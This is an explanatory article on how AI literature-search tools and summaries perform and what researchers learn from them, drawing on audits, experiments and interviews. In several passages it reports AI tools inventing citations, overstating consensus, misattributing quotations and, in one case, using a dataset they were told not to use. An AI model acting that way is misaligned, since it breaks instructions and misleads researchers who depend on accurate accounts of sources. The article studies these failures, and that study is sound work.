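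Subscriptions may not explain the whole gain, because logging in also got the agents past websites that had blocked automated access. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the American Meteorological Society's 11 articles, free or not, because the society's site blocked its requests. The site did not block Codex, which found eight.

An index can also miss relevant articles because it covers too little of their text. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text. This exact-phrase search is an extreme case, since an article that mentions the plume in passing is unlikely to do so in its abstract. A pharmacologist asking whether a drug impairs memory would find many of her papers through their abstracts, so paywalls would probably hide fewer of them from her.

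A hidden access block is easier to deal with than a ranking by embeddings. "The publisher's site refused access" is a complete explanation that anyone can understand, and an agent's search record may well contain it. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to check that record for places where the tool was blocked, and to search publishers' sites themselves.

### Reading papers the tools already have

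In the next part of the audit, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads) each received all 102 PDFs and no web access, so poor access to the papers could not explain any mistakes. Each tool had to build a table with one row per article, recording among other things how the article used the term.

All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, so their recall was 100%. But Codex also classed 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. Their precision was therefore:

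- Codex: 18 / (18 + 66) = 0.21
- NotebookLM: 18 / (18 + 65) = 0.22
- Claude Code: 18 / (18 + 34) = 0.35

Labeling all 102 articles substantial without opening any would also give a recall of 100%, with a precision of 0.18 (18/102). Codex and NotebookLM were only slightly more precise. A researcher who relied on Codex's table would think that 84 of the articles discussed the plume in depth, but only 18 do according to the benchmark.

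Many audits combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The F1 score is 0.51 for Claude Code and 0.35 for Codex. Whether a mention is substantial or passing is partly a matter of judgment, and the audit counted every departure from Schultz's own classification as an error. Differences in judgment might explain a few of these errors, but they are unlikely to explain 66.

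The quotations were much better. Each tool had to support its rows with a quotation and a page number, and a script checked these against the PDFs. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 and gave the wrong page for 52 of the rest. A user who checked one of Codex's rows would have found a real sentence on the right page, but the row could still have been wrong about the article, because an article can mention the plume without the plume mattering to it.

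The three tools then wrote syntheses of the 102 articles on ten set themes, including the origin of the air and the points on which researchers disagree. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review, scored them without knowing which tool had written which. They used five criteria, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores for truthfulness and insight were:

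| Tool | Truthfulness (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Truthfulness (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for truthfulness than for insight, though Schultz scored Claude Code almost the same on both. But they gave identical scores only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently. The prompt may have lowered the insight scores, since it had strict rules against unsupported statements and no request for interpretation. The reviewers had no human-written synthesis to score, so the ratings don't show whether a person would have done better under the same rules.

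Their written comments are more informative. When asked where the literature agrees, all three tools were too confident, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden such claims without evidence. Both direct quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis were wrong. It attributed one to a 2024 article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. However, Codex and Claude Code suggested topics for future research close to those in Schultz's review, such as tracing where the air comes from and studying plumes that produced no storms.

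All of these results come from one topic and one run of each tool, on entry-level paid plans. Login conditions were uneven in the main search, so the ranking of the five tools is weak evidence about the models behind them. The team tested general-purpose tools, not specialised ones such as Elicit or Asta. It ran the searches in July and August 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

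Recall can also be low on topics other than the Spanish plume. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite PaperAsk, a 2026 benchmark on which three language models missed more than 60% of the relevant literature when asked to find papers on a topic. The large gain from logging in suggests that a better model alone would not fix the problem.

### Lists that change from run to run

The Spanish plume audit used only one run per tool, so it couldn't measure how much a tool's list changes when someone asks again. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) examined this in four widely available tools over sixteen runs, using both plain-language prompts and Boolean queries. For each of the first 20 records in a run, Kudelka checked whether the paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, worked and led to the right paper. She also compared the results with a list she had built from Scopus, Web of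 Science and Google Scholar.

Kudelka found that plain-language prompts often returned fewer papers than she had asked for, produced repeated errors in the records, and overlapped little with the baseline. Boolean queries returned more records that a reader could check, but the results still changed between runs. She concludes that the set of papers can vary even when every record is correct.

Suppose one run returns 20 genuine, relevant papers, and a second run also returns 20, eight of them also in the first list. Both lists would pass any check of their references. But a user who stopped after one run would have only 20 of the 32 papers the tool could find, and no reason to suspect there were more.

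In independent tests collected in the AI Search Evidence Wiki on Aaron Tay's site, Elicit has shown higher precision but lower recall than the searches used for completed reviews, and its results have varied when testers repeated a search. According to the wiki, there is no evidence that any AI tool generally beats conventional library search.

These tests tend to be small. The University of British Columbia's wiki lists one that compares Elicit with a single umbrella review (a review of reviews) and another that covers only osteoarthritis. High precision and modest recall suit a scientist who wants a few good papers quickly, but are a poor fit for a systematic review, because reviewers can quickly discard irrelevant papers but can't assess relevant ones that the tool missed.

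### Invented references and famous papers

The tools in these audits searched for papers, but a language model can also produce references from memory, and it may invent them. In one of the largest tests of this, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), ten models produced 69,557 citations in four fields without searching. Software looked for each citation in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Citations that scored 80 or more counted as real.

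On that standard, between 11% (GPT-5-mini) and 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the models' citations counted as fabricated, but these figures are too high. More than half of the citations that failed had scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for a sample of 75 from that range, it classified 71 as genuine. Counting all the citations in that range as real lowers the models' fabrication rates to between 9% and 24%, and the rate across all ten models from 42% to 17%. Most of the remaining failures were garbled versions of real papers, and only about 2.5% of all the citations bore no detectable resemblance to anything in the databases.

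Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. Every model fabricated more when asked for recent work than for classics.

A tool that retrieves its sources largely avoids this problem. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in their five scored searches or in the syntheses, but they did find wrong titles and page numbers. They also found one invented article in a sixth search, which they had excluded because NotebookLM had used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to.

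Real references can still give a distorted picture of a field. Between 77% and 92% of each model's confirmed citations were open access, while Naser puts the usual share of the literature at 50% to 55%. The median confirmed paper had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. But the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" references, which partly explains the high citation counts.

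Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty in *Citing Less Critically* by not asking models for famous papers. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language technology and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works cited. Again working from memory, the models had to write the missing sentence and name real papers to cite in it.

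The models preferred highly cited papers when citing work in support of a claim. The supporting papers DeepSeek-V3.2 chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose. When the models cited work to disagree with it, this preference was much weaker, and in two models it reversed, but they picked papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did. The preference for older work remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at papers old enough for the models to have been trained on.

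The human authors were biased toward their own circle, citing themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the models. A scientist who takes suggestions from a model may therefore hear about more work from outside her circle, though much of it will already be widely cited.

Naser also found that titles produced by only one of the ten models matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles produced by three or more. A researcher could therefore keep only the references that several models produce, which would remove most invented references, but probably most obscure papers too.

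### Lost criticism and lost caveats

In the same experiment, the models criticised cited work less often than human authors did. A language model labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or neutral. Of the human authors' citations, 21% were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% neutral. For the six models, the contrasting share was between 11% and 17%. Where the human author had been critical, the model's sentence was supportive in 12.5% to 31% of cases. The opposite change, from support to criticism, happened in only 4% to 8%.

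The models filled gaps in the text without seeing the critical sentences that belonged there, so their errors were wrong predictions, not misreports. They produced too little criticism, and five of the six wrote more supportive sentences than people had. A tendency to default to neutral mentions, the most common kind of sentence, could explain the shortage of criticism but not the surplus of support. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

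The labels are a weaker point. Liu and colleagues report moderate agreement between the judge and three human annotators, yet they write in their limitations section that the labels were not validated against human judgment. A second judge model found even fewer critical sentences. All the papers come from one field, and researchers in other fields may criticise differently.

A scientist who lets a model draft her related-work section could therefore get a less critical account of her field than she would have written. She may notice this if she knows the papers, but otherwise she could come away thinking that two rival groups agree.

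A model's summary can omit details that limit a study's scope, so that the conclusion looks more general than the article supports. Padarha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, describe this as the finding of Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). Suppose a trial found that a high dose of a drug impaired word recall in patients over 70, and a model summarized this as "the drug impairs memory." Nothing in the summary is invented, and it cites the right paper, but it leaves out the dose, the patients' age and the kind of test. A pharmacologist needs those details to answer the what-if questions on which understanding depends.

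A more basic fault is that medical answers often cite sources that don't fully support their claims. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe SourceCheckup, an automated check for this problem that Wu and colleagues built in 2025. Between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven language models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher because a single unsupported statement makes a response fail.

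An unsupported statement may still be true, and the model may have learned it in training, but a reader who sees a citation after it will reasonably assume that the cited paper supports it. Whether the model drew the statement from the source it cites is a separate question. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 30% rate may not apply to current tools.

### Audits with better results

Some evaluations are more positive. A review cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues covered 37 studies of language models in systematic reviews of health research. The models were considered promising in 54% of the studies, while 24% were neutral and 22% were negative. In another study, GPT-4 Turbo answered eight specific questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy, measured against answers that people had checked.

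In *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar, a specialised tool that retrieves passages, drafts an answer with citations, and revises the draft using its own feedback. Experts preferred its answers to those of other experts 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller open model. This is direct evidence that a machine-written synthesis can be as useful to a specialist as a human one. It is weaker evidence about omissions, since someone comparing two answers may not know which papers both lack.

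On 3 December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* covered a paper in which Oxford and Imperial College academics reported that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster. The description fits the study by Padarha and colleagues, who built AgentSLR, a system that screens papers and extracts data from them. They tested it against reviews by epidemiologists at Imperial of dangerous pathogens such as Ebola, Lassa and Zika. The test set contains 16,248 articles with the experts' decisions on which to include.

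For an average pathogen, the system screened 9,132 abstracts and 1,102 full texts and extracted data from 395 articles. This took 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work, a 19.3-fold speed-up. An earlier abstract, *AgentSLR*, reported a 58-fold speed-up, but that figure compares calendar days, so part of the gain comes from the system running overnight.

Padarha and colleagues also measured how many relevant articles the faster screening missed. When a model screened the abstracts and then the full texts, recall was 0.81, so it missed about a fifth of the articles that the experts had kept. When it screened only the full texts, recall rose to 0.89, but converting the PDFs into text cost $303 instead of $37. Recall was highest, at 0.92, when people screened the abstracts and the model screened the full texts. This overstates how well the combination works, because recall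 was measured against the experts' own decisions, so nothing they decided at the abstract stage could count as a mistake.

Extracting data was harder. The system had to fill in standard fields such as a disease's incubation period and the population it applied to. None of the five models tested averaged an F1 above 0.67. Six epidemiologists reviewed a sample of the output, and when the system reported that a paper contained a model of how the disease spreads, they agreed with it only 40% of the time. The system repeatedly failed to distinguish a paper's new findings from earlier work that it cited. The Spanish plume tools made a similar mistake when they treated a mention of the plume as a discussion of it.

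The earlier abstract claimed performance "comparable to human researchers", but the current version concludes that the models aren't yet reliable enough to use unsupervised in epidemiology.

Newer systems are improving on these scores. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *ReviewPilot* that their system scored higher than AgentSLR against the same experts' labels with each of three language models. Its best F1 scores were 0.78 for screening and 0.79 for extracting five fields. But they had refined the system using its scores on the same articles, so it might do less well on a new review.

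AI speeds up a whole review less than it speeds up the steps it automates, because people still have to set up the search and check the results. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, a British government case study, timed two versions of one review, including the people's work. The human-only version took 117.75 hours and the AI-assisted version took 90.5, or 23% less. Analysing the selected papers took 56% less time with AI, but selecting them took 14 hours instead of 10. Because the study compared only one review of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance or to the people involved.

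### Which errors a user could notice

Readers can see some errors in the output itself. Gemini's report gave a total of 35 articles but named 16, a mismatch anyone could find by counting. NotebookLM drew a diagram out of text characters that neither expert could understand. Phrases such as "absolute consensus" should make any scientist wary.

Other errors look fine, but a quick check reveals them. An invented reference has no working DOI, or has one that leads to a different paper. A text search of the PDF won't find an altered quotation. Users can find out whether a list is unstable by running the search again, though few would think to when the first list looks good.

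Misreadings take longer to catch. A tool can quote a real sentence from a passing mention, report a conclusion without the dose, or describe a critical paper as supportive, all with genuine citations. To notice, the user has to read enough of the paper to know what it argues, so the tool saves her little time on that paper. She might reasonably do this for the three or four studies her argument depends on, but not for all 79 that Claude Code cited.

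Checking the cited paper would not always expose an error. One of the Spanish plume syntheses described the plume as a layer of warm, moist air, but the original 1968 definition is a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a careful user who followed the citation might well have found a published paper that agreed with the synthesis. It took a reviewer who knew the field to recognise that the paper was also wrong.

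Nothing in the output shows that a paper is missing. The pharmacologist could check every quotation and read every cited article in full without learning that a publisher's website had blocked her tool. She could find out only from the search record, a second search done another way, or a colleague who asks why she hasn't cited the largest trial.

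## Experiments on what people learn from AI summaries

The pharmacologist could have a complete list of papers and an error-free summary and still know little about the trials. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test readers, usually by assigning people at random to learn about a subject with or without AI, then comparing what the two groups know or can do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ from people who don't. Most participants so far have been students or members of the public, and few were reading research papers.

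### Summaries compared with web links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun expected people to gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches, even when the facts were the same. Someone who searches the web has to open pages, compare them and put together an account, while a language model provides a finished one. They also predicted that people who learned from summaries would give thinner and less original advice.

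*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people recruited online imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group looked the subject up on Google, the other asked ChatGPT, and everyone then wrote advice for the friend.

ChatGPT may have given different information from the websites, so the second experiment held the content constant. Its 1,979 participants each typed one query and received the same prepared results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third experiment, participants used Google to prepare advice on a healthier lifestyle. One group had ordinary search results and the other had AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary.

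People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it, and their texts were shorter and more alike. Melumad and Yun then showed advice to 1,501 independent evaluators who did not know how the writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the evaluators found the advice based on language models less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

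In one version of the experiment in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), the model supplied live web links with its summary, but participants still reported shallower knowledge than those who had searched. Melumad explained that people who already had a summary felt little motivation to read the original sources.

None of these measures tests knowledge. Participants rated their own learning, and the other measures cover how long they spent or what they wrote. Someone who knows a lot about tomatoes may still write only four lines to an imaginary friend, especially if, as Hedrih notes, her pay does not depend on the quality of the advice. The blind ratings are better evidence than the self-reports, but they reflect the effort people put into writing as well as what they knew. Hedrih adds that later experiments gave the same result on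 topics that mattered to the participants personally.

With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If 1,104 people are split evenly into two groups, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) With that gap, the average summary reader would still do better than about 45% of the searchers. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a difference exists than that it is large.

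Melumad and Yun think summaries are less useful than web search for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. This includes how to plant a garden or run the next trial of a drug, but not whether the drug impairs memory. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment that also compared ChatGPT with a search engine for online research. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, and the searchers engaged with the subject in more depth.

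### After the assistant is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three experiments on how people perform once they lose access to AI. The participants were 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading comprehension, which is closer to what scientists do with papers.

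The reading experiment began with 201 people, who each answered one practice question from the SAT, an American college admissions test, without help. They then answered five more with a sidebar. One group's sidebar had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which they could ask for the answers. The control group's had general test-taking tips. The sidebars then disappeared, and everyone answered three final questions alone. Liu and colleagues left out 33 people who had failed an attention check or got the opening question wrong.

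| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after using AI | Correct without AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 13-percentage-point gap in reading amounts to about 0.4 of a question out of three. Part of the gap arose because the AI group gave up on more questions, with a skip rate 7 percentage points higher than the control group's. Even if the AI group would have answered all of those extra questions correctly, skipping would explain only about half of the gap, and wrong answers explain the rest.

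The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 learning problems, a minimum that weak participants could easily reach if GPT-5 gave them the answers. That left 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group. In the second version, they selected people by an unaided test at the start. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

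Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second version how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarifications. This suggests that asking for hints does less harm, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. Those who said they had not used it scored 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had received help. These non-users may have been more determined, even though the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems.

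The final three reading questions used new material, so they measured how well people read it after working with AI, not what they remembered from the five earlier questions. The nearest equivalent for the pharmacologist would be closing a summary and opening a paper herself. She might read it less patiently than if she had been reading papers all along.

The experiment can't show how long the effect would last, since the unaided questions came immediately and the whole session took about 13 minutes. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations: that fast answers may make ordinary work feel slow by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do alone.

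### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) obtained nearly the opposite result with a stronger test of learning. In supervised sessions, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay about it, some with generative AI and some without. All then took tests of facts and concepts without AI, immediately and again a week later. Access to AI raised the immediate scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of those who worked without it. The gain was still there a week later.

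Essay quality changed little while the students had AI, but the essays they wrote a week later were better in style and relevance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always leaves people with shallower knowledge. However, the students learned about one topic for one task, and they were not trying to work out why studies disagreed.

In *RELAY* (May 2026), Chan, Han and colleagues tested lay readers on summaries of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose medical reviews doctors widely use. Each of the 50 participants first read three plain-language summaries written by Cochrane's experts. For three other reviews, each participant asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and the chatbot then wrote a new summary tailored to the conversation. GPT-4o drafted the comprehension questions, and medical annotators chose which ones to use.

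Participants averaged 9.83 out of 12 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Both sets of texts were summaries, so the difference can't be due to reading a summary instead of the original. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers understood human-written summaries better than machine-written ones, despite rating them about the same. Conversation may therefore have helped more than the machine's prose did.

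One weakness is that everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have raised the later scores, though Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either set. Participants had also spent time asking about each abstract before they read its personalised summary. The sample shrank from 83 people at the first stage to 50 at the end, and those who finished may have been unusually patient.

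Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity of explanation and faithfulness to the research. But these ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension scores (0.08 at most). A reader who finds a summary clearer may not have understood it any better, which fits the older experiments on illusions of understanding.

Personalisation also had a drawback in a separate test, in which Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries for particular readers. When GPT-5.2 received a reader's survey data, its summaries covered 56% of readers' questions, up from 43%. But the share of its added explanations that a checker could confirm, using five extracts of medical papers, fell from 64% to 51%. Some of the unconfirmed explanations may be true, since five extracts cannot cover everything. When the prompt described the reader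 in a first-person story, 6.5% of the summaries by one small model, Qwen3-4B, reinforced a bias, but GPT-5.2's summaries never did.

The participants had not read these summaries, so their better scores and the weaker explanations relate to different texts. Even so, some of the larger drops in comprehension seem to have followed conversations in which the chatbot speculated or distracted from the main findings. A comprehension test based on the abstract might not detect a false explanation that a reader had also picked up.

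Reviews of other teaching experiments are positive on average. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that mostly associated language models with better learning, but notes that nobody has yet followed learners over the long term. For students of medicine and related subjects, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids with 955 participants. The average gain in knowledge was 0.53 standard deviations, but the evidence was of very low certainty. A new trial would be likely to find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, so the average is little help in predicting the effect of any one tool.

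Averages can also hide differences between readers. In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues found that these tools affected comprehension differently in weaker and stronger readers. Scientists are practised at reading papers in their own field, so a benefit or harm found in the general public may not apply to them.

### Tests with research papers

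As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured how well graduate students or working scientists know a literature after learning it from AI summaries. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) lists as future work the closely related question of whether heavy use of language models changes how people acquire and keep research skills.

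Some experiments come fairly close to testing what people learn from AI summaries. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) gave 56 University of Pennsylvania students, with about one year of research experience on average, a real research paper and then a quiz. The students read the paper either with AI-made links between its parts or in a comparison version. In *TableTale* (2026), 24 master's and junior PhD students read excerpts from papers and checked claims aloud against the data tables. Both experiments test comprehension directly, but their software helped people read a text in front of them, whereas Scholar QA gives the pharmacologist an account of papers she may never open.

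*LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) reports a longer study, in which participants read six papers over two weeks, answered at least 18 critical thinking questions about them, and took tests before and after. This design can show whether people become better critics of a paper, but not whether they know how a group of papers fits together, which they are supposed to learn from a synthesis.

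Other studies with research literature recorded behaviour and opinions. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used an academic search engine with and without AI summaries above the results. Fifteen preferred having the summaries, eight preferred not having them, and seven had no preference. On average, they rated the summaries 5.2 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.8 for reliability, but they rarely expanded them beyond the first four lines. The study did not test what participants learned, and given the ReLay results, it would be unwise to infer learning from their ratings.

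The scientists in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) wrote a report on climate research with an AI assistant. Afterwards, 31% of them agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral. People can't easily judge this about themselves, since someone whose thinking has narrowed may not notice what they failed to consider. But the scientists added most of the final report's content themselves, so they did more than approve a summary.

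In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had Claude select papers and write a 1,500-word review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but on closer reading they found it engaged with the papers only superficially. They concluded that reading a review is not like having read the papers. That is surely right, but it is also true of reviews by human experts.

### Hidden workings or lost effort

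Showing people how a tool works should help if they learn less because they cannot see how it works. But if the reason is that the tool reads and compares the papers for them, they could have a full record of its steps and still know little about the papers.

The experiments by Melumad and Yun suggest that people learned less from AI summaries because they put in less effort. The people who learned more were also using a black box, since Google's ordinary search ranks pages by a secret method. Live links made the summaries' sources visible, but this did not close the gap when people had little interest in following them. A well-written encyclopedia article would also have spared people the work of comparing websites, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

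In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had 405 students aged 14 and 15 in English schools study two passages, then tested them three days later. Students who took notes, with or without a language model, understood and remembered more than those who used only the model. Most students nevertheless preferred the model and thought it more helpful. The model was equally opaque whether or not students took notes, so opacity can't explain why notes helped.

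Programming is a similar case. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used a coding agent, which writes and edits programs largely by itself, with people who used a chatbot. The agent users showed less understanding of their own code on three of the four types of question, even though they could inspect every line. A scientist who receives a synthesis with all its source passages attached is in a similar position, although prose is easier to skim than code and readers may remember more of it.

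More effort does not always produce more learning, however. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared several ways of making notes on a text, including some in which the AI wrote the note and others in which the reader had to write something. In an experiment with 36 people, comprehension was no higher with the methods that involved the reader more. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to make tools laborious in the hope that users will learn more. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, too, students learned more with a tool that could have saved them work. They may have put the effort into questions they would not otherwise have asked.

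In Melumad and Yun's study, people who read summaries spent less time learning, so they may have learned less partly because they stopped sooner. A scientist could use the time she saves to read summaries of other papers or to read the most important trial closely. An experiment that lets people stop when they like cannot show which would teach her more.

On balance, people's reduced effort explains these results better than the tools' hidden workings do, though none of the experiments varied only how much of a tool's workings people could see. Transparency may still help readers who are willing to make the effort. The pharmacologist could learn the dose in a minute from a link to the right passage, but only if she opened it.

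## Studies of researchers using the tools

Researchers who know their field bring more knowledge to an AI answer than most people in those experiments could. They recognise authors' names and often have a sense of which papers should appear. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (April 2026), Sanjana Gautam, Yujin Choi and two colleagues asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they explored a literature with AI. This method can catch doubts that people would have forgotten by the time they filled in a questionnaire.

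Eleven of the 15 participants were doctoral students, most of them well into their doctorates. The others were two postdoctoral researchers, a faculty member and someone from the steel industry. Their fields ranged from astrophysics to the history of industrial labour.

Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants started from a paper close to their own field and explored it with a language-model tool of their choice. Next, they used Research Rabbit, which maps papers by citation links and similarity, to pick out two to four lines of research and outline a review. They then followed one of those lines further in Elicit and judged the summaries and outlines it wrote. Finally, they discussed how they might use such tools in their projects.

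Nine of the 15 had concerns about where the tools got their information. A doctoral student in library science did not know how many databases one tool covered, so he could not have reported his sources with certainty. Another participant, who works on AI and religion, could not see why a tool added the papers it did after a search. Gautam and colleagues inferred from his complaint that when a paper is absent, a researcher can't tell whether the tool filtered it out or failed. The pharmacologist would want to know which, because she could dispute the tool's assessment if it had processed paper B and rated it irrelevant, but should search somewhere else if the tool never reached it.

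Seven participants objected to the tools' confident tone. One complained that the software always gave an answer, even one that had little to do with the question, and he gave up on AI tools after this happened repeatedly. A neuroscience student told ChatGPT that a citation did not exist, and it apologised and produced more. She also received real citations unrelated to her topic.

Gautam said in UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (October 2026) that participants grew more suspicious of a tool the more confident it sounded. The main problem for these researchers may be that if every sentence sounds equally certain, they have to check all of them or guess which ones to check.

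### How they checked, and what it cost

All 15 found ways to compensate. They trusted papers by people whose earlier work they knew, as the labour historian did when she recognised key figures in her area. When they knew nobody on the list, they looked at the methods, the journal and the citation count. Citation counts are a weak check on a tool such as Scopus AI, which already uses them to rank papers.

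Eight participants checked names, years and citations by hand, often several times each. Some wrote much longer prompts to get more specific answers, and three said this also took time and effort. A climate scientist asked for references and the reasoning behind an answer, though a tool's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

Ten participants used AI only for tasks they considered low-stakes. One of them, who studies virtual reality and mental health, used ChatGPT and sometimes Perplexity for background, an overview of the literature, "or finding a research gap". Finding a gap is riskier than it sounds, because reporting one means claiming that no paper fills it.

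Gautam and colleagues report that some of this checking took a good deal of time, but they give no timings. Participants still thought the tools helped them find relevant papers faster, especially in unfamiliar fields. But those are also the fields where researchers recognise the fewest authors and find it hardest to tell when a citation is irrelevant.

Features that should make checking quick do not always work. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, tested five tools that answer questions about uploaded papers and found that the passages the tools highlighted as sources often did not match the answers. Searching the web for a suspicious reference can fail too. In Silverchair's *Five things researcher interviews taught us about AI and trust*, a participant said that search engines' AI summaries increasingly describe nonexistent papers as real.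 Another interviewee had read about a 2020 paper by his own supervisor that turned out to be invented, which he was unusually well placed to discover.

Nearly all these checks concern papers the tool has shown. A participant could notice a missing paper only if she already knew of it or knew enough to suspect that something like it existed.

### Evidence from animal studies

Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026), in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who use animal studies in their work, including laboratory scientists, animal welfare officers and regulators. The participants differed far more in their use of AI than in their worries about it.

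A professor of behavioural neurobiology refused to let AI extract data from papers because it conflicted with his habit of reading them closely. A scientist at a pharmaceutical company had largely replaced manual searching with Gemini Deep Research and EMET, a tool from BenchSci. A corporate animal welfare officer had stopped using AI to find papers after it returned too many that did not exist.

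An official at a federal authority used a language model to write search strings for PubMed. This took seconds or a couple of minutes, and reading the results became the slowest part of the job. The user can still inspect the search, as with Elsevier's Query Builder.

A data analyst in animal welfare research never relied on a single AI tool, in case it missed relevant papers. Of the habits participants described in the two studies, this one addresses that risk most directly, but the Spanish plume audit showed that it only partly solves the problem.

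The pharmaceutical scientist raised the possibility that AI might systematically make animal findings sound more applicable to humans than the studies justify. Checking references would not settle whether it does, because every citation could be correct and every sentence defensible while the choice of emphasis made a drug look more promising than it is. He had not measured such a bias. Noticing it would take someone who knew how often results from the kind of animal studied had failed in patients.

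Even knowing where to look for mistakes can be difficult. A doctoral researcher who used AI to screen several thousand papers found that it did worse than expected on simple yes-or-no decisions and better on complex ones. Someone who checked only the complex decisions would have missed the errors in the simple ones.

AI is seldom replacing a systematic search, which participants in these interviews said they usually had no time for. They relied instead on PubMed, Google Scholar, reference lists and colleagues, and some gave priority to well-known journals or laboratories. The neurobiology professor skips papers that use behavioural tests he considers irrelevant to the human illness. He too leaves evidence out, but he knows his rule and can defend it to a colleague who disagrees.

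### One review with different amounts of AI

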